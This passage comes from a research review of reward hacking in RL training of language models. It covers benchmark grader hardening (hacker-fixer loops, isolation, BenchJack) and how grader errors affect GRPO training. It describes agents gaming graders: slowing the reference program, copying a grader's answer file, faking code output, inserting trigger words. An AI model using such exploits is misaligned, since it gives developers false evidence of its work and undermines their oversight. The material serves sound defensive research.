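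Most gaps have a more ordinary cause. One SQL database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones because its features worked separately but not together. The researchers say this was not deliberate cheating, and they found few deliberate exploits when they reviewed the programs. The name "reward hacking gap" is therefore misleading. Some gap would appear without any exploitation, because a test that combines several features can fail in more ways. If each feature works 95% of the time, independently of the others, a test of one feature passes 95% of the time and a test of four passes 0.95^4, or 81%, of the time, which is a gap of 14 points.

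In Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, the renamed puzzle is exactly as hard as the original, so the gap reflects only dependence on names. SpecBench's gap combines cheating, bugs and lack of ability. This mix helps explain why weaker models had larger gaps in SpecBench, while more capable models generally cheated more in ImpossibleBench.

*SpecBench* reports in its abstract that the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The detailed results give 27 points, and the figure is for the 90th percentile, the gap that only a tenth of runs exceed. The fit is loose (R² = 0.21). Still, the worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000, so visible tests can be especially misleading for large programs.

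To find out whether better visible tests would help, the researchers added tests that combine features. The gap for the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests the agents could make the features work together once a test required it. The gap grew by 25 points for the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks.

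## How far hardening closes the gaps

Hardening means changing a grader, or the environment it runs in, so that it rejects work it used to accept by mistake. A model judge can be trained further, as with Master-RM. Hardening the other kinds of grader means editing code, and any edit that blocks an exploit may also make the grader reject correct solutions.

### Adding checks for known faults

Hardening is easiest when the developer already knows the faults. Ray created this situation with three deliberately careless graders, for arithmetic answers, tool calls and short Python functions. The arithmetic grader, for example, took the first number in a reply as the answer. Ray generated wrong submissions to exploit such faults, then added checks one at a time and regraded the submissions after each one.

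| Grader | Check added | Wrong submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | None | 83% |
| | The reply must mark its final answer | 23% |
| | Final answers must not contradict each other | 23% |
| | Numbers must match closely | 0% |
| Tool calls | None | 87% |
| | Right tool name | 75% |
| | Right argument values | 37% |
| | No extra fields | 25% |
| | No repeated fields | 12% |
| | Nothing around the tool call | 0% |
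| Code | None | 55% |
| | Printed text no longer counts as a result | 26% |
| | Hidden tests | 0% |
| | Function name, then a time limit | 0% |

All three graders reached zero, but success was almost guaranteed because Ray had written the faults, the wrong submissions and the repairs. A further experiment used a search procedure to optimise submissions for reward, and counted a submission as correct if the strict grader accepted it. Ray acknowledges that the zeros apply only to the generated cases.

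The table is also a poor guide to which check matters most. The tool-call rates are almost exactly 7/8, 6/8, 3/8, 2/8, 1/8 and 0, and Ray lists eight kinds of faulty tool call. If the eight kinds were equally common, as these fractions suggest, checking the argument values removed the most errors only because it covered three kinds. On real tool calls, the most valuable check would depend on which mistakes models make. The order of the checks matters too. Checking the function name removed nothing, presumably because programs with the wrong name had already failed the hidden tests.

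A search that saw only the verdicts found a wrong submission that passed the careless graders within two tries in 94 of 100 trials for arithmetic and 98 of 100 for tool calls. It never found one that passed the strict graders, but it could choose only from a fixed pool of submissions.

Of the two real mathematics checkers that Ray compared, the stricter one had lower coverage. This did no harm in the test, because it accepted all 40 correct answers and failed to parse only wrong ones. On real model outputs, some of the unparsed replies would probably be correct. In all ten of the more lenient checker's false positives, the reply contained the right number but didn't mark it as the final answer. Another designer might reasonably accept such replies.

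### Patching one exploit at a time

Developers usually don't know all the faults in advance. They discover an exploit and patch it, which may leave others open.

Wang and colleagues used a coding agent to patch the exploit that BenchJack had found in each of the ten benchmarks they had audited. The original exploits then succeeded on almost no tasks. But when the researchers ran BenchJack again, it found new exploits, and only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

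The four benchmarks that held up (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro) tended to keep the agent well separated from the grader and to read the agent's output in a fixed format. After three rounds of patching and attacking, fewer than 10% of their tasks were exploitable, and WebArena and OSWorld reached 0%. Wang and colleagues chose these four for the longer experiment because they had done well in the first one, so the result doesn't apply to benchmarks with worse designs. For instance, if the agent's code runs in the same process as the grader, it can usually get around the checks that patches add. The 0% also depends on BenchJack, which was used both to find the exploits and to determine when none were left.

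### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues turned repeated patching into an automatic procedure, the hacker-fixer loop, with separate language models acting as attacker, repairer and honest solver. Before it starts, the solver gets up to four attempts at the unmodified task, and the researchers drop any task it can't solve. Each round then has three steps:

1. The hacker tries to pass without solving the task. It gets three attempts and can read summaries of its earlier failures in the round. If all three fail, the loop stops and declares the task robust.
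2. The fixer reads the successful attack and edits the grader or its environment to block it.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the patch stays. If not, the loop discards the patch and gives the fixer a record of the failure.

The third step is necessary because a fixer could otherwise block every attack by rejecting everything.

Zhong and colleagues added two features to help a weak hacker harden a grader against stronger hackers. The first lets the hacker read the grader's source code. On one KernelBench task, where the score is the reference program's running time divided by the submission's, a hacker with the source slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, for a reported speedup of 93,862 times. None of 49 attacks without the source did this, although the task description was in principle enough to suggest it.

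The second feature is a shared store of patches. Many tasks in a benchmark use the same grading software, so a patch for one can protect the others. Fixers may add only general patches to the store, not ones tied to a particular task.

### KernelBench, and patches that blocked everybody

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on 100 KernelBench tasks with Gemini 3 Flash as hacker and fixer. They then tested the result with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro on a single task, multiplying two square matrices. The test included 133 "hinted" attacks, where they described one of 15 published exploit strategies to the attacker, and 49 "unhinted" attacks, where they only told it to cheat. It also included 49 honest attempts.

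| Version of the grader | Hinted attacks that passed | Unhinted attacks that passed | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 5, raw patches | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Final, raw patches | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The final raw patches blocked every attack but also every honest solution. One patch had disabled the standard PyTorch function for compiling custom code, which the task instructions demonstrate and honest solutions normally use. The loop didn't reliably detect this because, to save time, the researchers had used the reference solution in the third step instead of a model, and the reference doesn't call that function. In round 11, a fixer happened to test a solution that did call it and repaired the patch, but later rounds copied the bad version back in from the shared store.

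After the run, Zhong and colleagues showed a model one rejected solution and had it relax the grader. The model removed two defences, and honest attempts passed again. This step needs its own test because it can also let attacks back in, as the table shows. At round 5, the same relaxation let most of Gemini's attacks through again, so until then the excessive restrictions had provided nearly all of the protection. By round 8, other defences had replaced them, and the relaxed grader still blocked every attack.

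Because the tasks share a grader, testing on one gives some evidence about the others. The final version of the grader for matrix multiplication contains patches from 13 other tasks and none from its own. But the test gives little evidence about exploits that depend on the mathematics of a particular task. None of the 49 unhinted attacks succeeded, which by the formula for clean results puts their success rate below about 6%. The 133 hinted attacks come from only 15 strategies, so they give less assurance than 133 independent attacks would.

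The researchers also collected the attacks once and regraded them with each version of the grader. This is a fair test for an attacker that never sees a verdict, but a model in training gets a reward after each attempt and could adapt to the new checks.

A version of the loop without source access or shared patches declared the task robust at round 2, even though 52% of the hinted attacks and 20% of the unhinted ones still passed. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded against the hardened grader exactly as often as against the original, 44% of the time with hints and 61% without.

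### Terminal-Bench, and the cost to honest solutions

Terminal-Bench is harder to harden because its tasks have less in common. Zhong and colleagues ran the full loop on 77 tasks, this time with a model as the solver. The success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks fell from 50% to 39% with hints, and from 39% to 17% without them. The most effective of the eight published strategies still worked 73% of the time, down from 87%.

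The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. According to the paper's conclusion, the loop preserved solver performance, but this 11-point drop is about as large as the drop in hinted attacks and is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011). In one task, where the agent has to debug a logistic regression, the fixer added a test that compares the program's gradients with those of the reference. The test blocks programs that fake convergence, but it also rejects a sound solution that adds regularisation, a common way to prevent overfitting.

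Versions of the loop with only one of the two extra features show a similar trade-off. The first row combines the results for the original tasks from all three runs, so its figures differ slightly from those above.

| Version of the loop | Hinted attacks | Unhinted attacks | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 51.6% | 42.3% | 79.2% |
| Shared patches only | 56.2% | 22.3% | 77.0% |
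| Source access only | 45.9% | 24.0% | 72.6% |
| Both | 39.5% | 16.9% | 64.8% |

With both features, the loop blocked the most attacks, but honest passes also fell the most. With shared patches alone, hinted attacks succeeded slightly more often. That increase could be due to chance, but it is larger and statistically significant when a model judge first removes attempts that solved the task properly. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the patches added scripts that these attacks could exploit.

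Whether such a repair makes a benchmark more accurate depends on how often models cheat. Suppose a model truly solves 60 of 100 tasks and tries to cheat on five of the others. At the original success rate of 39%, cheating adds about two points, so the model scores 62, which is two points too high. Hardening removes about one of those points, but if it also rejects 14% of correct solutions, as the fall from 76.1% to 65.2% suggests, the score drops to about 52, which is eight points too low.

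If the model instead tries to cheat on all 40 tasks it can't solve, its score falls from 76 to 58, which is much closer to the truth. This calculation may overstate the damage, because some of the lost passes could have been wrong solutions that the old grader accepted. But a model judge flagged only five of the honest passes as illegitimate, so there were probably few such solutions.

### Moving the grader out of reach

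Some faults disappear when a developer removes access that the agent never needed. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks such as searching a large log file, without telling them to cheat. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers that belonged to the grader and copied them. When Thaman removed the folder containing that file from the agent's environment, o3 solved the task honestly. Such simple changes lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points (a relative drop of 88%), which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and did not reduce task success. Fixed rules detected the exploits, so the remaining rate would not include new kinds of cheating that the rules missed.

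In an October 2026 paper that continues the work on the hacker-fixer loop, Zeng and colleagues isolate the grader before the loop begins. The grader runs in a fresh environment, and only files on a list are carried over from the agent's environment. Their software creates the list by running the reference solution and recording which files it changes. The first list is broad, typically including the agent's whole working folder, and the fixer can shorten it later.

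Each patch also goes through a more thorough check. A model reviews the patch for changes to what the task requires, then the patched grader has to accept a set of known honest solutions, and finally a solver attempts the task from scratch. On a task to build an image classifier, the patched grader accepted all 11 known solutions, but the fresh attempt failed because it needed a file the patch had removed from the list. The fixer put the file back on the list and kept its other checks.

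GPT-5.6 Luna hardened 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and three stronger models tested the results, with three attempts per task in each condition. A third kind of attacker, called verifier-aware, could read the current grader's source but received no hints. The table gives the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

| Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench | Before | Grader isolated | After the loop |
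|---|---|---|---|
| Unhinted attacks | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Hinted attacks | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Verifier-aware attacks | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Isolation alone blocked most of the hinted attacks. The hints described the same eight strategies as before, all of which interfere with programs on the grading machine, so they are much less effective once grading moves elsewhere. The hints may even mislead the attacker, since all three models succeeded less often with hints than without them after isolation. The 5.2% is therefore not a worst case.

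Isolation had almost no effect on attackers who could read the grader's source, and after the loop they still succeeded in 63% of attempts. They got past the final grader at least once on 72% of tasks. Zhong and colleagues argue that the unhinted rate is more realistic because an agent normally doesn't see the grader's source during training or evaluation. But many benchmarks publish their graders, and Zeng and colleagues plan to release the hardened ones. An agent with internet access, or a model trained on the code, would then be closer to the verifier-aware attacker.

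The loss of honest passes was much smaller than in the earlier study. Both studies included Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose honest pass rate fell by less than two percentage points in this study, compared with 11 in the earlier one. The better validation probably helped, but the tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much.

### Two other benchmarks

Isolating the grader on KernelBench takes more than a separate environment, because the grader has to run the submitted program to time it. Zeng and colleagues therefore also moved the timing into a separate process. They hardened 53 KernelBench tasks with a different model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and 155 tasks from SETA, the large collection of generated terminal tasks, with Luna. These are Opus 5's results:

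| Benchmark | Attempts | Before | Grader isolated | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Unhinted | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0% |
| | Hinted | 67.9% | 3.8% | 0% |
| | Verifier-aware | 98.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| | Honest | 98.7% | 100% | 98.1% |
| SETA | Unhinted | 90.1% | 62.8% | 35.1% |
| | Hinted | 98.7% | 39.1% | 15.9% |
| | Verifier-aware | 98.9% | 95.1% | 74.2% |
| | Honest | 95.3% | 96.3% | 90.3% |

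On KernelBench, isolation stopped nearly all the attacks that didn't use the source. On SETA, most of the unhinted attacks still worked after isolation, probably because many of SETA's checks are too shallow. A fabricated report that satisfies a weak check works just as well when the grader runs on another machine. The repairs had to make the graders run the submitted program or compare its output with independently computed results.

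Hardening SETA also cost more honest passes. Opus lost five points and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost eight, falling from 92.5% to 84.5%.

One KernelBench task shows why a single repair often isn't enough. The first attacks tampered with the reference's stored results or copied them. After the fixer protected those results, the hacker returned correct results during the correctness check and ones that took less computation during the timing. When the fixer began checking the timed results too, the hacker computed one correct result and reused it, which worked because every timed run had the same input. The fixer then supplied a new input for each run. The next three attacks failed and the loop marked the task as robust, but Opus 5 found an exploit that moved the work to where the timer didn't measure it.

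### Which parts of the procedure matter

Zeng and colleagues tested whether repetition helps by comparing the loop with a single repair, in which the fixer received up to 15 successful attacks on the isolated grader at once. They also ran the loop with parts removed. The table shows Opus 5's results on the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| Procedure | Unhinted attacks | Verifier-aware attacks | Honest attempts |
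|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation only | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Isolation and one repair, with validation | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Isolation and one repair, without validation | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Full loop | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Loop without validation | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |
| Loop with a hacker that can't see the source | 25.8% | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| Loop with a fixed file list | 24.2% | 86.6% | 93.8% |
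| Loop without isolation | 33.3% | 92.8% | 91.2% |

In the paper's text, Zeng and colleagues compare the full loop with the unvalidated single repair, and the gap is nine points for verifier-aware attacks. The validated single repair is a fairer comparison because the loop also validates its patches, and that gap is 20 points. The loop's extra computation may explain part of it. The loop cost an estimated $153 in model fees and the single repairs $25, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to attribute the gap to repetition alone.

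Most of the benefit against unhinted attacks came early. Their success rate fell from 30.1% to 18.3% after two rounds and to 13.1% after five, and the remaining ten rounds lowered it by only one more percentage point. The success rate of verifier-aware attacks kept falling, from 72.9% after five rounds to 63.1% after fifteen, so further rounds mainly help against attackers who know the grader.

Without validation, the grader blocks another five or six percentage points of attacks, but its honest pass rate falls by 20 points. A developer who looked only at attack rates would therefore choose the worse grader. Removing any one of the three validation steps left the honest pass rate between 87.6% and 93.5%, presumably because each step catches some of the same bad patches as the others.

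Isolation was the only part the repair loop couldn't replace. Without it, 15 rounds of repair lowered hinted attacks only from 95.4% to 82.0%, while isolation alone lowered them to 18.3%. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that patches don't hold when the agent and the grader share an environment.

### How strong is the evidence?

Before hardening, Opus 5 could exploit 295 tasks across the three benchmarks without hints. Afterwards, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them, or 68%. Those tasks may still be exploitable, because an exploit that works one time in five has a 51% chance of failing three times in a row. The average over all attempts is more informative, since it is based on 306 attempts for Terminal-Bench. Even so, differences of two or three points between versions of the loop could easily be due to chance.

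GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the three attackers, also decided which passing attacks were real exploits. Any exploit it mistook for honest work would make the attack rates too low. The honest attempts had no such review, so their pass rates may include wrong solutions that the grader accepted. If the hardened grader rejected some of those wrong solutions, it rejected fewer correct ones than the figures suggest.

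The choice of tasks probably favours the method. Luna could both solve and exploit the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and they have known honest solutions to replay. Opus 5 already succeeded in 93% of its honest attempts, so the study provides little evidence about very hard tasks. Those may have no known solution besides the reference, and a solver that nearly always fails can't show whether a patch is too strict. For SETA, Zeng and colleagues started with 241 tasks and kept the 155 that Luna could solve and whose reference solution still passed after isolation. The reported loss of honest passes therefore leaves out any tasks that isolation broke.

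Such a loop can be worth running even if the final grader isn't secure. Hardening cost about $1.50 per terminal task and $4.40 per KernelBench task in recorded model fees, much less than having an engineer examine each task. These estimates leave out some of the model calls for judging and review. The official Terminal-Bench repository has adopted an earlier version of the loop to look for exploits. When the loop is used this way, a person can review the patches, and a missed exploit leaves the benchmark no worse than before.

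### Requirements that no check can observe

Improving the grader can't repair some tasks. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the data. Secure deletion and ordinary deletion leave the same visible state inside the container. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the grader would need access to the underlying storage, which the container doesn't provide.

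A similar problem arises when a task requires a particular method but asks only for a result. In one task from the terminal audits, the agent had to capture network traffic to identify the servers that a program was contacting. Instead, it read the addresses in the program's source code and reported them correctly, so no check of the report alone could detect that it hadn't captured the traffic. The designer could generate the addresses while the program runs, to keep them out of the source, or could record the agent's commands. If the addresses are all that matters, dropping the required method and accepting the report would be simpler.

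## What grader errors do in training

A hardened grader still makes some mistakes, and in RLVR each mistake produces an incorrect reward. The effect on training depends heavily on whether the mistakes are random or systematic.

Most experiments on this question use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes a group of replies to each problem, often four or eight, and the grader gives each reply a reward. To get each reply's advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the reply's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely. If every reply in a group gets the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

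### Random and repeatable errors

Suppose a grader makes random errors, with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10%. If the model gives the same wrong answer 100 times, the grader rewards it about 5 times, compared with about 90 times for a correct answer. Individual rewards are unreliable, but over many samples the correct answer is rewarded far more often.

Now suppose the grader always accepts one form of wrong answer, which makes up 5% of the model's wrong answers, and rejects all the others. An audit would find the same error rates. But 100 replies of that form earn 100 rewards, more than the 90 earned by 100 correct answers. Training therefore favours that form, and the FPR rises as the model uses it more.

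### Correcting rewards for known error rates

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a correction for random errors. Let r be the true reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward from the grader is

FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR)r

The factor in brackets is Youden's J, so errors shrink the average difference between correct and wrong answers from 1 to J. To undo this, Cai and colleagues replace each observed reward R with

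(R − FPR)/(1 − FPR − FNR)

This applies the pass-rate correction to a single verdict. With the error rates above, an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.95/0.85 = 1.118 and a rejected one gets −0.05/0.85 = −0.059. A correct answer then gets an average reward of 0.9 × 1.118 − 0.1 × 0.059 = 1, and a wrong one gets 0.05 × 1.118 − 0.95 × 0.059 = 0, the same as with an error-free grader.

Gupta and Joshi note that in GRPO the correction has to come after the advantages are calculated. If it comes before, it has no effect, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

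A second correction needs only the FNR. It weights accepted replies by FNR and rejected ones by FNR − 1, or 0.1 and −0.9 in the example. Correct answers then have an average weight of zero and wrong answers −0.85, so the model learns by moving away from wrong answers. To estimate the FNR during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of the rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model, such as the one from *TinyV*. The estimate assumes that the checker never accepts a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule-based reward with real graders.

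Both corrections assume that the grader accepts every wrong answer with the same probability. If it always accepts one wrong form, each reply of that form gets a reward of 1.118, the same as an accepted correct answer. The average over all wrong answers is still zero, but that doesn't help because training reinforces particular replies. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Zhu and Kang in which the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, and the second correction failed even with the true error rates. Neither correction has been tested against false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

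### How much random noise training tolerates

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use J to predict whether training improves a model at all. If w is the probability of a wrong answer to a problem, their simplified model of GRPO gives its rate of change as

dw/dt = −η(J/σ)w²(1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so wrong answers become rarer if J is above zero and more common if it is below zero. At J = 0 there is no systematic change. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks, accuracy rose or fell as the equation predicts.

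Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as J is positive, noise affects how fast a model learns but not the final result. The slowdown can be large, however. In their model, w eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if the grader has no false negatives, and to 1/t if it has some. Cutting the remaining errors to a tenth therefore means training for about three times as long in the first case and ten times as long in the second. In a training run of fixed length, a model that learns more slowly finishes with a lower score. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when false negatives dominated and 14.6 when false positives did, compared with 20.8 without noise.

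A benchmark score can also rise when J is zero. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and Olmo models trained with random rewards gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. A rising benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a grader works.

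Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured the effect of noise by training Qwen3 8B on MBPP and deliberately flipping test results. In their main experiment, they flipped the results for a whole group of replies at once, with a new random draw each time a problem came up. Other papers often cite the result as tolerance of up to 15% noise. The current version reports a loss of less than 1 point at every tested rate up to 20%, about 2 points at 30%, and a substantial drop from 40%. It does not claim a general threshold, and the 95% interval at 20% noise includes a loss of 2.9 points.

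Flipping every grade in a group is a mild form of noise. It exactly reverses each advantage, so at a 20% rate, 80% of groups move the model in the right direction and 20% move it in the opposite direction, which leaves 60% of the signal. Flipping the grades of individual replies also scrambles their ranking within the group. The table shows the best validation score with 10% noise of each kind.

| What was flipped | Best score | Runs |
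|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 4 |
| All results for a group | 0.891 | 6 |
| One test for a whole group | 0.893 | 2 |
| All results for one reply | 0.864 | 2 |
| Single test results | 0.854 | 2 |

Real graders probably make many errors of the last two kinds, which led to losses of about 4 points at only 10% noise in this experiment. Plesner and colleagues also added no noise to one part of the reward, the penalty for replies without a code block. The untrained model often ran out of space before finishing its code, so some of the improvement under heavy noise may come from learning to finish.

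They also replaced the tests with model judges, whose errors aren't random. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score reached 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but a larger share of the results the smaller one accepted were wrong. They did only one run with each judge.

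### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and repeatable errors. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer exactly, and added one kind of error at a time to the grader. Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the problems. The table shows their accuracy after 500 training steps.

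| Error added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers with a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any reply containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
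| Accepts any reply containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random grader errors lowered Qwen's score slightly and Olmo's by up to 13.5 points. The repeatable false negative did almost no harm because the models learned to avoid the marker that triggered it. In a more extreme test, the grader rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and Olmo fooled the language detector.

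The repeatable false positives did much more damage. When the grader passed any reply containing "Certainly", the model learned to open with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. Once every reply contained it, they all passed, so the advantages were zero and learning stopped. When the word was "python", the model wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output instead of doing the arithmetic, and accuracy collapsed.

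To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated a conditional advantage for each trigger. This is the average advantage, under a perfect grader, of the replies that contain it. It is positive if those replies are right more often than others. They then trained Olmo about 60 times, each time with a grader that accepted a different three-word phrase. These are four of the runs:

| Accepted phrase | Share of replies before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
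|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrases that accompanied correct answers led to a plateau. Of the two phrases that accompanied wrong answers, the more common one became dominant and the rarer one disappeared. The runs tended to follow this pattern, with exceptions.

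The grader's initial false positive rate did not predict the damage. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the grader made fewer errors at first, but the model ended up worse, probably because it learned to answer too high or too low. For an instruction-tuned Qwen model, even the smallest tolerance they tried, 1 in 10,000, led to a plateau, and every larger one led to collapse. The cascade that Xin audited used the same 1 in 10,000 tolerance.

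A repeatable error does less harm if it doesn't always occur. When the grader accepted wrong replies with the trigger "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the error. At that rate, a wrong reply with the trigger earns an average reward of 0.5, so a model that can do the sums earns more by doing them.

Occasionally using a perfect grader also helped. Using one every tenth step was enough to turn the plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required using one every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger and combined it with correct arithmetic.

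### Zhang's experiment with a real test suite

Zhang studied the errors of an existing test suite, rather than chosen errors like those in the work of Egashira and colleagues. Zhang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps on the same 250 MBPP tasks, with five random seeds. Half the runs took their rewards from MBPP's original tests, and the other half took theirs only from the much larger set of extra tests in MBPP+. Zhang then used extra tests to score all the models on 292 other tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval.

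Zhang preregistered the main analyses, fixing them before seeing the relevant data, and calls their results confirmatory. In the most important analysis, which compares scores on the held-out tasks, the models trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher than those trained on the weaker tests. The one-sided 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the preregistered margin of 1.5. Training on the weaker tests therefore reduced ability by a small amount at most.

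However, the margin is generous given how little the models learned. Training added about 2 points overall (2.3 to 2.9 on the MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on the HumanEval tasks), so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain. Weak tests could do more harm in a longer or more effective training run.

The other main confirmatory result is that an audit before training predicted which tasks would produce false positives. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false positives during training. On the 77 training tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. For two other models, the correlation was 0.81 (deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct)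 and 0.70 (Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct).

Such high correlations are less surprising when training changes a model so little, because the model keeps making the same mistakes. The audit still helps decide which tests to repair. Gupta and Joshi report that fixing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of the false positives. But the audit works only if a stronger set of tests already exists.

Zhang labels the remaining results exploratory. The models trained on the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward, with no matching gain on the held-out tasks. Part of that extra reward went to programs that weren't clearly wrong, since Zhang's audit confirmed only 47.57% of the first model's false positives as wrong code (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). That share also depends on the audit's rules. It was 68.84% under the first version, before Zhang excluded more programs that had failed for other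 reasons, such as faulty extra tests or time limits.

The exploratory results suggest that training mostly kept mistakes the models already made rather than teaching them new ones. The share of false positives didn't grow, even when Zhang extended the training to 800 steps. For 9 of the 11 most persistent sources of false positives, the same wrong outputs were at least as common among passing programs before training as after. On held-out tasks that the audit flagged, the models trained on the original tests scored 1.60 points lower. But five tasks account for 60% of that gap, and it did not clearly appear in the other two models.

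Zhang limits all these claims to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short training runs. With five seeds, the experiment can't reliably detect a true gap between about 0.2 and 1.5 points.

### Damaging a perfect grader one part at a time

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a security policy allows or blocks a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can calculate exactly which features determine each decision. If a request is blocked because of the user's role and the destination, a good explanation cites only those two features. The true score, from 0 to 1, rewards citing the features that determine the decision and penalizes citing others.

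The researchers then damaged this grader in different ways. Before training, they measured each version's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations (counting ties as half). The table compares this error with the model's true score after 150 training steps. The true score was 0.731 before training. Where the table lists two scores, they come from separate runs.

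| Grader used in training | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks that the cited features are sufficient | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks for missing features but not irrelevant ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
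| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |

The graders in the third and fourth rows are optimistic, meaning they give explanations too much credit. Neither penalizes irrelevant features, so the model learned to cite more of them. One explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. The model's decisions were nearly always right, so the grader that checked only the decision passed nearly all its replies, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

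Random misreading at rates of 15% and 30% left the model worse than before training, and about as bad as the optimistic graders did, although Arunkumar and colleagues describe it as merely diluting the signal. With ten features, a 15% chance of misreading each one means that about 80% of replies have at least one misread feature, so this is much more noise than in Plesner and colleagues' 15% condition.

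Two other imperfect graders did no measurable harm. One used an outdated policy with a missing rule, and the other used Claude Haiku to identify the cited features. Both gave inaccurate scores but mostly ranked explanations correctly, and GRPO depends mainly on the ranking.

The size of the damage did not replicate. In the original runs, the grader that checked sufficiency lowered performance by 0.218 compared with the exact grader. In ten runs with different software and settings, it again lowered performance every time, but only by 0.017 to 0.096. None of the several explanations tested accounted for the difference. Selection error is therefore useful for finding risky graders, but it can't yet predict how much damage they will do.

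### Auditing accepted answers during training

Developers usually have no perfect grader to compare theirs with. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) examines what developers can learn from the training record alone. The analysis assumes that the grader accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones.

A rising reward can hide falling accuracy. Suppose the grader accepts 50% of a model's answers at first and 60% later, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. If the grader never rejects a correct answer, the model's true accuracy has fallen from 45% to 42%.

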